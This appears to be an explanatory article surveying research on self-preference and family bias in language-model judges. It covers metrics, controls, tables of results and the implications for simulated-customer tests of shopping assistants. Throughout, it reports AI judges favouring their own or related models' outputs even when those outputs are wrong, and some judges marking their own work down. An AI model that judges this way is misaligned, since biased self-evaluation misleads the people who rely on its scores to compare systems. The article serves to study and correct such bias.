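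Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions that exactly one of them got right. The judge was right on 70 of these and picks its own answer on 68 of them. It was wrong on the other 30 and still picks its own answer on 18. It therefore picks itself 86 times, and 68 of those choices (79%) are justified. Its harmful self-preference is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%.

On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because Qwen2.5-72B seldom got a problem wrong that the other model got right, so the 86% is a share of a small number of cases. Among the 11 judges in the study, better problem-solvers were generally better judges, and their votes for themselves were more often justified.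 On maths and factual questions, they also tended to have higher harmful self-preference, meaning they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

None of these measures works directly for scores on a scale, where a judge can also be severe or lenient towards everybody. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates the two. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the judge's score:

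judge's score = baseline + judge's severity or leniency + slope × human score + self-preference, if the output is its own

The full formula also has terms for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness, and for family bias, which is favouritism towards related models. In one of the paper's illustrations, the slope is 0.8, self-preference is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. The judge then gives an output that people score 0.5 a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. Self-preference can also go unnoticed, because it can make a worse output look equal to a better one. If people score the judge's own output 0.2, the judge gives it 0.41, almost the same as the 0.40 it gives the other model's output, which people scored 0.5.

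Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this method to 5,364 outputs from nine models, each rated by three trained annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human scores could explain, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1. But the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by about the same amount, so self-preference could determine which of them ranks higher.

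Noise in the human scores could create the same pattern. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.28 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time because most scores were high. A regression that uses noisy scores to correct for quality removes only part of the difference in quality, and the rest would look like self-preference in strong models and its opposite in weak ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models, and Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with averages from unrelated judge models, which makes noise a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a preference that the judge models share.

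### The objection that judges are only guessing

A judge that gets a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and it might choose the same answer if another model had written it. Similarly, someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct whether they or someone else wrote it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) built a control group to test this. They took questions that the judge had answered worse than a reference model, and found other models that had also answered them worse than the reference. The judge then compared each of the other models' answers with the same reference answer. Since it had written neither, any votes for the worse answer couldn't be self-preference.

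excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

If a judge votes for its own worse answer 60% of the time and for other models' worse answers 52% of the time, the excess is 8 points. Harmful self-preference, as Chen, Wei and colleagues define it, would be 60%.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by both Chen groups. They used 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty and 10.4% to judges favouring their own work. The abstract describes the 89.6% differently, but the introduction and conclusion both give this meaning. The table shows some of the results.

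| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers, in points | Number of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended requests | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
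| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

The top row supports the objection most clearly. Chen, Wang and colleagues had reported a gap of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model whose answers the gold judges almost always ranked below Llama-3.1-70B's. Using the same answers, Roytburg and colleagues found that it voted for the worse answer half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. Its choices were effectively random, and random voting gives a weak model far more votes than its answers deserve, whether or not that model is the judge.

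The 89.6% can mislead, though, because it depends heavily on how many mistakes the judges made overall. If a judge tosses a coin, the control group explains 100% of its votes for its own worse answers, even though those votes were never self-preference. The excess in percentage points is more informative. The 89.6% matches the plain average of the percentage reductions across the 50 combinations of judge and task that remain without the news summaries. In those 50, judges voted for their own worse answers about 39% of the time on average, and for other models' worse answers about 34% of the time.

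The average excess of five points is modest, but individual judges ranged from no excess to more than 20 points. Across all the tests, including those on summaries, the excess remained statistically significant in about half. On factual questions, it was significant for all five Qwen2.5 models, rising from 2.8 points for one of the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Larger models generally showed a larger excess, but they also made fewer mistakes, so their figures are based on fewer questions.

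The control group works only if the other models' answers are as bad as the judge's, but "worse than the reference" can mean anything from a small slip to nonsense. If the judge's errors were more convincing than other models' errors, the judge would appear to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only other models that had given the same wrong answer, and then only models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise.

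The comparison was less controlled for the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both voted for their own worse summaries about 20 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. Some of the control summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost to the reference. The result is therefore weak evidence of negative self-preference, where a judge marks its own work down.

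Roytburg and colleagues also measured how evenly each judge's votes were split, and found about the same uncertainty whether it was judging its own worse answers or another model's. They take this as further support for their explanation. But a 60–40 split in favour of the judge's answer is as uncertain as a 60–40 split against it, so this measure doesn't show which way the votes lean.

The control group also weakens the case for having judge models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control group the benefit was inconsistent. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without making it fairer to other models. On maths problems, for example, the excess for Qwen2.5-7B was 9.4 points when it answered directly and 18.9 when it reasoned first.

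### Self-preference on a checklist

Most of the tests so far asked a judge to choose between two answers. Many developers now use rubrics instead, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply contains no commas. The judge sees one reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. This should leave less room for the judge's own preferences, especially when a program could check the criterion.

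Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference persists even so. They looked at criteria that a reply had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

ratio = share of failed criteria the judge passes in its own replies ÷ average share it passes in unrelated models' replies

Self-preference can be measured by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the rate for other models accounts for general leniency, so their failures serve as a rough control group.

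On programming tasks, where the criteria were tests the code had to pass, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. On simple formatting and wording instructions, most judges' ratios were slightly above 1, but the difference was clear for only a couple.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it sounds, because it compares two kinds of rare mistake. About 97% of its verdicts on the programming tests were correct. The two error rates could be 20% and 1%, or 2% and 0.1%. A good programmer's failures are also harder to spot, because code that breaks in one unusual case looks much like code that works.

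Pombal and colleagues tested that possibility by grouping the code according to how accurately all 12 judges had assessed it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, including the two hardest, and was zero in the easiest. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, fell from 6 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains part of its result.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations with medical chatbots, allows a closer equivalent to Roytburg and colleagues' control. The researchers compared GPT-5's judgments of its own replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5's, using only criteria that both models had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own replies 1.46 times as often as Claude's (95% interval 1.32 to 1.62). Many of these criteria are matters of opinion, and the researchers had to rely on a majority vote of five judge models to decide which replies had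 failed. Still, if GPT-5 were only guessing on difficult criteria, it should have wrongly passed Claude's replies about as often as its own.

Across all of HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual severity would predict, and the smallest Gemma 3 model gave itself nearly 11 points more. Other judges were harder on their own failures than on those of other models, including Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio was 0.71. Judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy.

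Pombal and colleagues also returned to the two early explanations, using nine judges with publicly available weights. They asked each judge whether it had written each reply. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own code when it recognised the code and 0.72 when it didn't. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' explanation, but it would also happen if a judge tended to claim code that it considered good, since it would then both claim and pass the same faulty programs. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could tell the judge who wrote the code, sometimes falsely, as Panickssery and colleagues did with summaries.

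Familiarity explains less of the self-preference. If judges only favoured predictable text, the ratio should fall to 1 when their own replies are compared with equally predictable ones by other models. Among the replies with the lowest perplexity, it was still 1.48 on the programming tasks, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. The researchers couldn't test this properly at higher perplexities, because the judges' own text rarely had such high perplexity for them. They also couldn't test GPT-5, so the judge with the largest ratio is again missing from the analysis.

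More reasoning didn't reduce the bias here either. Setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason harder raised its accuracy on the formatting and wording instructions from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. A majority vote of five judges from different developers worked better, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's code on the programming tasks from 20 to about 4. The remaining bias comes partly from mistakes the judges share, which a vote can't correct.

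### Judging against better human work

The newest judges in these controlled tests date from 2025. The research group Epoch AI has evidence on more recent models from tasks that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. The group grades them by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models on these tasks, including the two in its title, from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work.

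This is a more serious error than favouring one of two equally good answers, because the models picked the worse work. It also shows that the problem has persisted as models have improved. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's grading, but still scored lower than the people whose work it was judging.

But self-preference is only one possible explanation for models preferring their own work to a person's. The models may favour text by any language model over text by people. They may also have failed to see why the human work was better, since Hong found that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research. And Epoch set the standard itself, so its graders may have preferred work done the way they would have done it.

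Roytburg and colleagues' control would separate most of these explanations. Claude Fable 5.2 could compare the same human work with a report of similar quality by GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra could compare it with one by Claude Fable 5.2. If each model chose the other's report over the human work as often as it chose its own, the problem would be poor judgement or a general preference for machine-written text. Using another company's model as the judge would then not fix it.

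## Judges that mark their own work down

Some judge models give their own text lower scores than equally good text by others, which is called negative self-preference. A low self-score alone doesn't establish it, because the judge may give everybody low scores, or its own work may be poor. Any claim that a judge is harsh on itself therefore has to specify whom it is harsher than.

### Choosing between equally good answers

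Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

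Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, one of which was its own. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. For a baseline, the same model judged pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers labeled one answer in each of these pairs the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

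self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer both times) − P(judge picks the target both times)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, so its self-preference was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229 (95% interval −0.270 to −0.183). That was the lowest of the 20 models, and the highest was +0.307, for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero. The table shows six of the 20. Its last column shows how often the judge picked the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

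| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the target | Self-preference | Right on clearly unequal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 55% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

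Four of the nine judges that marked their own work down don't belong in the count. When one answer was clearly better, they picked it less than 80% of the time, which is below the researchers' cut-off for a competent judge. DeepSeek-R1 did little better than chance, and its choice usually changed when the answers switched order.

Claude passed the competence check, but its score has another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it can't. By their definition, each answer in a baseline pair takes a turn as the target. The judge can pick only one of the two, so its tastes cancel out, and the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and always writes the shorter one will never pick its own. Its baseline will be 0.5 and its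 self-preference −0.5, even though authorship has no effect on its choices. Claude's −0.229 could also mean that Claude writes in one style and prefers another. It would help to know how often the other judges passed over Claude's answers in the same pairs.

The study also relied on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to determine which answers were equally good. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs, a respectable rate given that the researchers had picked close cases. But if the two scoring models slightly overrate Claude's answers, Claude would be right not to choose them. The study shows that Claude judges its own answers less favorably than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

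The breakdown by task type is less reliable than the overall scores. For one Qwen3 model, it shows a self-preference of at least 0.336 on each of three task types that together make up 86% of the requests, which is inconsistent with the model's overall self-preference of 0.124.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one at a time, before giving a verdict. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five separate comparisons. The bias fell by 31.5% on average in four models that favoured themselves. Most of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three averaged a fall of less than 20%. Having the judge explain its reasoning first didn't reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

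It is unclear exactly what the judges did in this test. The paper describes a majority vote across the five comparisons, but the published prompt has the judge decide on overall quality and print a single letter, so there are no votes to count. The researchers also didn't try the method on Claude or any other judge that disfavoured itself, so there is no evidence that it corrects harshness.

### One set of scores, two standards

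Comparing a judge with other judges can give a different result from comparing it with people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work for the payments company Visa, made both comparisons in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. They had five models explain what makes a merchant risky. Each model wrote a set of five short rationales, ranging from very low risk (such as supermarkets) to very high risk (such as betting sites). Every model then scored all five sets from 0 to 10 on accuracy, quality, consistency, completeness and practical use. So did 26 payments experts, who didn't know which model had written which set.

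The researchers measured bias as a judge's score for a set minus the average score from the other four judges. GPT-5.1 gave its own set 8.80 and the other judges gave that set 9.13 on average, a difference of −0.33. The table also shows differences from the experts' average. The figures for other models' sets are averages derived from the published scores.

| Judge | Own set, compared with other judges | Other models' sets, compared with other judges | Own set, compared with experts | Other models' sets, compared with experts |
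|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.22 | −0.01 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.31 | −0.27 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | −0.06 | +0.79 | +0.38 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.14 | +1.03 | +0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.14 | +1.14 | +0.56 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude look self-critical next to the other judges because those judges were lenient. As a group, the models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts'. GPT-5.1's scores for its own set almost exactly matched the experts', while Claude's were 0.20 points higher, though the experts varied enough that this difference could be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models' scores for their own sets were realistic.

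That settles whether their self-scores were too low, but not whether they scored their own sets more harshly than others. Claude was nearly as strict with other models' sets (−0.27) as with its own (−0.31), so it seems to be strict in general. GPT-5.1 is harder to classify. It matched the experts on its own set but scored the other sets 0.34 points higher than they did. Its narrower scoring range could explain part of this. Its averages ran from 8.30 to 9.02, while the experts' ran from 7.73 to 8.88, so the sets the experts ranked lowest had the most room to gain, and they had ranked GPT-5.1's own set second.

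The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.1's set and Claude's, because the experts rated them almost the same (8.81 and 8.88). GPT-5.1 rated Claude's set 0.22 points above its own, and Claude rated its own set 0.28 above GPT-5.1's. The other three judges also preferred Claude's set, by 0.20 to 0.36, so neither model stands out. However, three of the 25 total scores are not the average of the five criteria, as they should be, and two of these errors affect this comparison. With the correct averages, GPT-5.1's gap becomes 0.42 and Claude's becomes 0.08, the widest and narrowest of the five judges, and both models appear to rate themselves slightly low. In a second round without model names, where these totals were averaged correctly, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.22, which is again unremarkable. If there is any negative self-preference here, it is about as large as the differences caused by the paper's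 arithmetic errors.

The study is also small, with only one set from each model. The prompt tells the judge to do ten independent scoring runs itself and report their average and spread. A model can easily invent the results of ten runs in one reply, so the small spreads in the paper don't show that the scores are reliable.

Removing the models' names reduced the bias towards a judge's own set by 25.8% on average, but did not change its direction for any model. However, GPT-5.1 was always labelled "Expert 1" and Claude "Expert 4", so if judges tend to favour whoever comes first, GPT-5.1 always benefited. The word "Expert" may also have suggested to the judges that the writers were people.

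### A newer Claude and its rivals

The clearest evidence of negative self-preference comes from newer models. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each write 30 texts, including essays, reports and academic pieces. All three then rated the writing quality of all 90 texts from 0 to 10, without being told which model had written each one.

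Popov predicted what each judge would give its own texts if it treated them like anybody else's. The prediction uses only the scores that models gave each other. For Claude, the calculation amounts to this:

predicted score = average Claude gives its rivals + average the rivals give Claude − average the rivals give each other

Suppose Claude gives its rivals 5.5 on average, they give Claude 6.3, and they give each other 6.0. The first average reflects how severe Claude is, and the second how good its rivals think its texts are. Both include the general level of scores, so subtracting the third avoids counting that level twice. Without self-preference, Claude should give itself 5.5 + 6.3 − 6.0 = 5.8. If it gives itself 5.5, its self-preference is −0.3.

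Claude scored its own texts 0.28 points below the prediction, and the difference was negative for 25 of the 30 topics. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own texts 0.34 points above the prediction, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 above. Unlike the Visa result, Claude's can't be explained by general severity, because the prediction already allows for it. But the reference is only two rival models. If GPT and Gemini both rate some feature of Claude's prose, such as its rhythm, more highly than Claude does, the disagreement will be counted as self-criticism.

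An older Claude model showed the opposite result when compared with people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, measured how much more often Claude Sonnet 4 preferred answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 10.1). This is family bias, because the two models are related. Length may explain part of it, since Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured the longer answer 6.6 points more often than people did.

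### "Your own" and "another model's"

Judges sometimes know, or think they know, who wrote a text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this belief alone. To remove the influence of writing style, they had models select story ideas instead of writing. Ten models each picked 20 ideas from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas, and did this 30 times. The models then rated the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

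Without labels, some judges seemed to mark their own selections down. Grok 4.3, for example, gave its own selections 3.68 on average and other models' 4.35. But weak selections got low scores from most judges, including the models that had made them. The researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. After they adjusted for the severity of the other eight and the quality of the selections, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. The effect varied a good deal from judge to judge, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that every judge was neutral.

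The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection got both labels, so one was always false. Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own, whichever model had really made it. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own, but they differed in how each label changed the scores they had given without labels.

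| Judge | Change when labelled its own | Change when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges, like the first two in the table, raised their scores for one label and lowered them for the other. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own but didn't lower them for work labeled as another model's, and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for all labeled work, but it was one of the two judges whose scores had barely varied.

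Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 1-to-10 scale, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The same label can therefore raise or lower a judge's scores for the same work, depending on the criterion.

Real model names have a different effect because they carry a reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude choose the best of three blog posts, one written by each model, for each of ten titles. Gemini chose its own post 45.3% of the time without names, but only 11.3% of the time with the true names attached. With those names, ChatGPT chose Gemini's posts even less often, 1.3% of the time, and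 Claude never chose them. Gemini's drop therefore seems to reflect a bias against its name that all three judges shared, rather than particular harshness toward its own work.

Names had less effect on the newer models. Popov put them in the filename, as in "Document_from_Claude". Claude scored its own texts only 0.02 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of a model's own name was also 0.02 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 0.16 for Gemini 4 Argon. However, larger effects on individual texts can cancel out in an average. In an earlier experiment with four texts Popov had written without AI, Claude scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under its own name than under a rival's, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher.

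### Why a judge might be hard on itself

Researchers have tested labels more directly than any other proposed cause. Labels clearly change scores, but they can't explain harshness that appears without them. The judges in Yang and colleagues' study saw only "Response A" and "Response B", and Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own work down even when the filename was neutral.

There is little evidence for the popular explanation that training causes models to give themselves low scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude's low self-scores may come from Anthropic's training method, in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts, and that OpenAI's training may penalise overconfidence. They didn't test either idea. Doing so would require two versions of a model that differ only in that part of their training.

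Existing results don't clearly support the idea that training models to criticise their own drafts makes them mark their own work down. Such training might make a model strict with everyone's work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was with the merchant rationales, but that would be general severity rather than negative self-preference. OpenAI's models also don't consistently mark down their own work, since GPT-6.1 Sol favoured its own texts.

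Style is a more promising explanation, but so far it has been tested only on judges that favour themselves. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a uniform style, self-preference shrank. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Popov tried this with Claude's text. If Claude stopped marking itself down after a rewrite that preserved the content, the original style must have caused the lower marks. Judges selecting among unlabelled stories showed no self-preference, which fits this explanation, but that result is only an average over many judges. Pombal and colleagues found that length matters too, with self-preference growing as a judge's own outputs got longer on medical and programming tasks, perhaps because longer outputs are harder to grade.

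### A harsh grader and an unimpressed customer

Claude's low scores for its own text are a different kind of gap from the one in the Rufus study, where Claude played the shoppers and rated their purchases lower than people did. Negative self-preference is the difference between the scores one judge gives to its own work and to the work of others. The Rufus gap is between a person and a model. Dana gave her hiking jacket a 5 and her digital twin gave its jacket a 4, but the model made neither jacket.

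The twin rated a jacket it had chosen, and the story experiment is the closest test of whether a self-critical model rates its own choices low, because the judges there rated selections rather than text. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. If the same happened when a twin rated "the product you chose", its satisfaction would have been too high. Picking story ideas is very different from shopping in character, so this is only a hint that self-criticism isn't the reason for the twins' lower ratings.

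The two effects are hardest to tell apart when one model plays the customer and also grades the agent that served it. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, normally uses Claude Opus 4.6 for both roles. When GPT-5.4 filled both roles instead, its own score as an agent fell by 13.1 points, while the other two agents lost 25.0 on average, which looks like family bias. When Gemini 3.1 Pro filled them, Gemini lost 7.9 points and the others 5.2 each, which looks like the reverse. The scores move in steps of about 2.6 points, which implies around 38 tasks, so the gap between Gemini's loss and the others' is about one task. The grader may not be responsible, because *Claw-Eval* also notes that different simulated customers reveal their requirements at different rates, and an agent can fail because its customer was slow to explain.

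## Whether self-preference distorts user-experience tests

In *Claw-Eval*, one model both played the customer and graded the agents. A company testing its own product may be in a similar position without knowing it, if the model it hires as a tester is related to the one inside the product. For self-preference to distort the results, four things have to be true:

1. The model giving the ratings is the model behind the product, or a relative of it.
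2. Models favour, or disfavour, text by themselves and their relatives.
3. They still do so when they rate a whole session for satisfaction, rather than choosing between two answers.
4. The effect is large enough to change what the company decides.

If one of these fails, the ratings can still be wrong, but self-preference isn't the reason.

### Was Claude behind Rufus?

The twins in the Rufus study ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the self-preference argument applies to them only if Rufus also ran on a Claude model. Rufus ran partly on Claude by November 2025, but Amazon's pages don't show whether it did during the study.

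Rufus first ran on Amazon's own model. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* describes training the model from scratch, mainly on the product catalogue, customer reviews and shoppers' questions. In an August 2025 post about running the custom model on its own chips, Amazon still described Rufus as "powered by a custom-built large language model" and didn't mention Claude, though it had little reason to list other models there. On 20 November 2025, Amazon wrote that Rufus combined its custom model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova, but didn't say when the change happened.

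The twins must have shopped between February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and late September, when Sun and colleagues posted their paper. Amazon could have added Claude before, during or after that period.

Even if the assistant already used Claude, Claude didn't write every reply. Amazon describes a router that picks a model for each type of query in real time, so a twin could have received one reply from Claude and the next from the custom model. The November post gives style advice as an example of a request that needs deeper reasoning, and a drill's wattage as one that a smaller model can handle. A twin looking for a wedding outfit may therefore have received answers from a different model than a twin checking a monitor's resolution. Amazon presumably knows which model wrote each reply, but outside researchers don't. Repeating the study now wouldn't settle the question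 either, because Amazon has kept changing the assistant, which it renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026.

### How far favouritism extends to relatives

A rater and a product often run on different models from the same developer, or on models with a less obvious connection. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines one such connection, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a larger model, and the larger model then judges the student.

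They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests. They trained copies of the same small model on each set of answers and had the three large models compare the resulting students. To measure favouritism, they took the share of comparisons a student won when its own teacher judged, and checked how far this was above its average with both teachers as judges:

leakage = (win rate with its own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

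The final score is the average of the two students' scores. If the students are equally good, and each wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%.

For students trained from the small model Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o against Gemini and 16.4% for Llama against Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o against Llama. Students trained from a Qwen model showed the same pattern. All the substantial favouritism involved Gemini, so something about Gemini as a teacher or judge may explain much of it.

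As in Panickssery and colleagues' study, a difference in the judges' skill could also produce a positive score without any favouritism. Here it could equally hide favouritism, if the judge that guesses taught the better student.

The results for more distant relatives are the most useful for a company choosing a rater. They come only from the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The last column shows each score as a win rate, assuming the students are equally good and the judges equally skilled.

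| The judge's relation to the student | Leakage score | Student's win rate with the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training data | 23.6% | 62% |
| The judge taught a model that then taught the student | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| The teacher's close relative (GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 8.9% | 54% |
| The teacher's older relative (GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 2.8% | 51% |

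Sharing a developer mattered much less than direct descent. Part of this difference may arise because the older judges were also weaker, and a judge that guesses more shows less of any preference. The connection is also hard to spot from outside. The judges could barely recognise their own students' text, although a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified which of the three teachers a student had 82.4% of the time. A company that chooses a rater from a different developer can still get one related to its product's model if that model learned from the developer's outputs.

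Style seems to account for a good part of the preference. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o against Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Putting a teacher's answers into the student's prompt as examples, without training the student on them, produced no favouritism (−2.7%). The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on writing and other questions without a single right answer, which are closer to questions about satisfaction.

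Models that read images show family bias too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models caption 4,500 pictures and score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each captioner's quality, they measured how far each judge's opinion of a model departed from the other judges' opinions. All 12 favoured their own captions. Among four models built on Alibaba's Qwen, nine of the 12 adjusted scores for one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, favoured two successors that reuse parts of it or build on its training data.

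Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies. They can't tell whether shared training data or something else explains it. Their scores are in standard deviations, so a judge can look very different from the others when the gap is only a few points. They also tested one-sentence captions, which are very different from a shopping session.

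With ordinary text, judges' bias toward models from their own family is usually small. When Pombal and colleagues tested formatting and wording instructions, all 12 judges wrongly passed failures by models from their own family more often than failures by unrelated models, by 1% to 34%, but the difference was clear for only three judges. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families. However, some Claude models score their own text lower, so a company can't assume that a judge related to its model will score it higher.

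### From single answers to whole sessions

Rating a ten-minute conversation differs from choosing the better of two paragraphs because the rating can depend on more than the assistant's style, including whether the customer got a refund. This could weaken the effect of a preference for familiar text, but a long conversation also contains more of that text, which could strengthen the effect.

Two recent studies suggest that self-preference persists. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), models handled customers' complaints over several turns, and four judge models scored the dialogues. After the researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale, every judge favored agents from its own family most. The effect was statistically significant for all four judges, but it was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

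Bodhwani and colleagues found something similar with 25 customer-service agents from six developers. They had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rate the conversations on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 was about 0.8 points harsher overall, so they compared the gap between the two judges for Claude agents with the gap for everyone else's:

family effect = (Claude's rating − GPT's rating, for Claude agents) − (Claude's rating − GPT's rating, for other agents)

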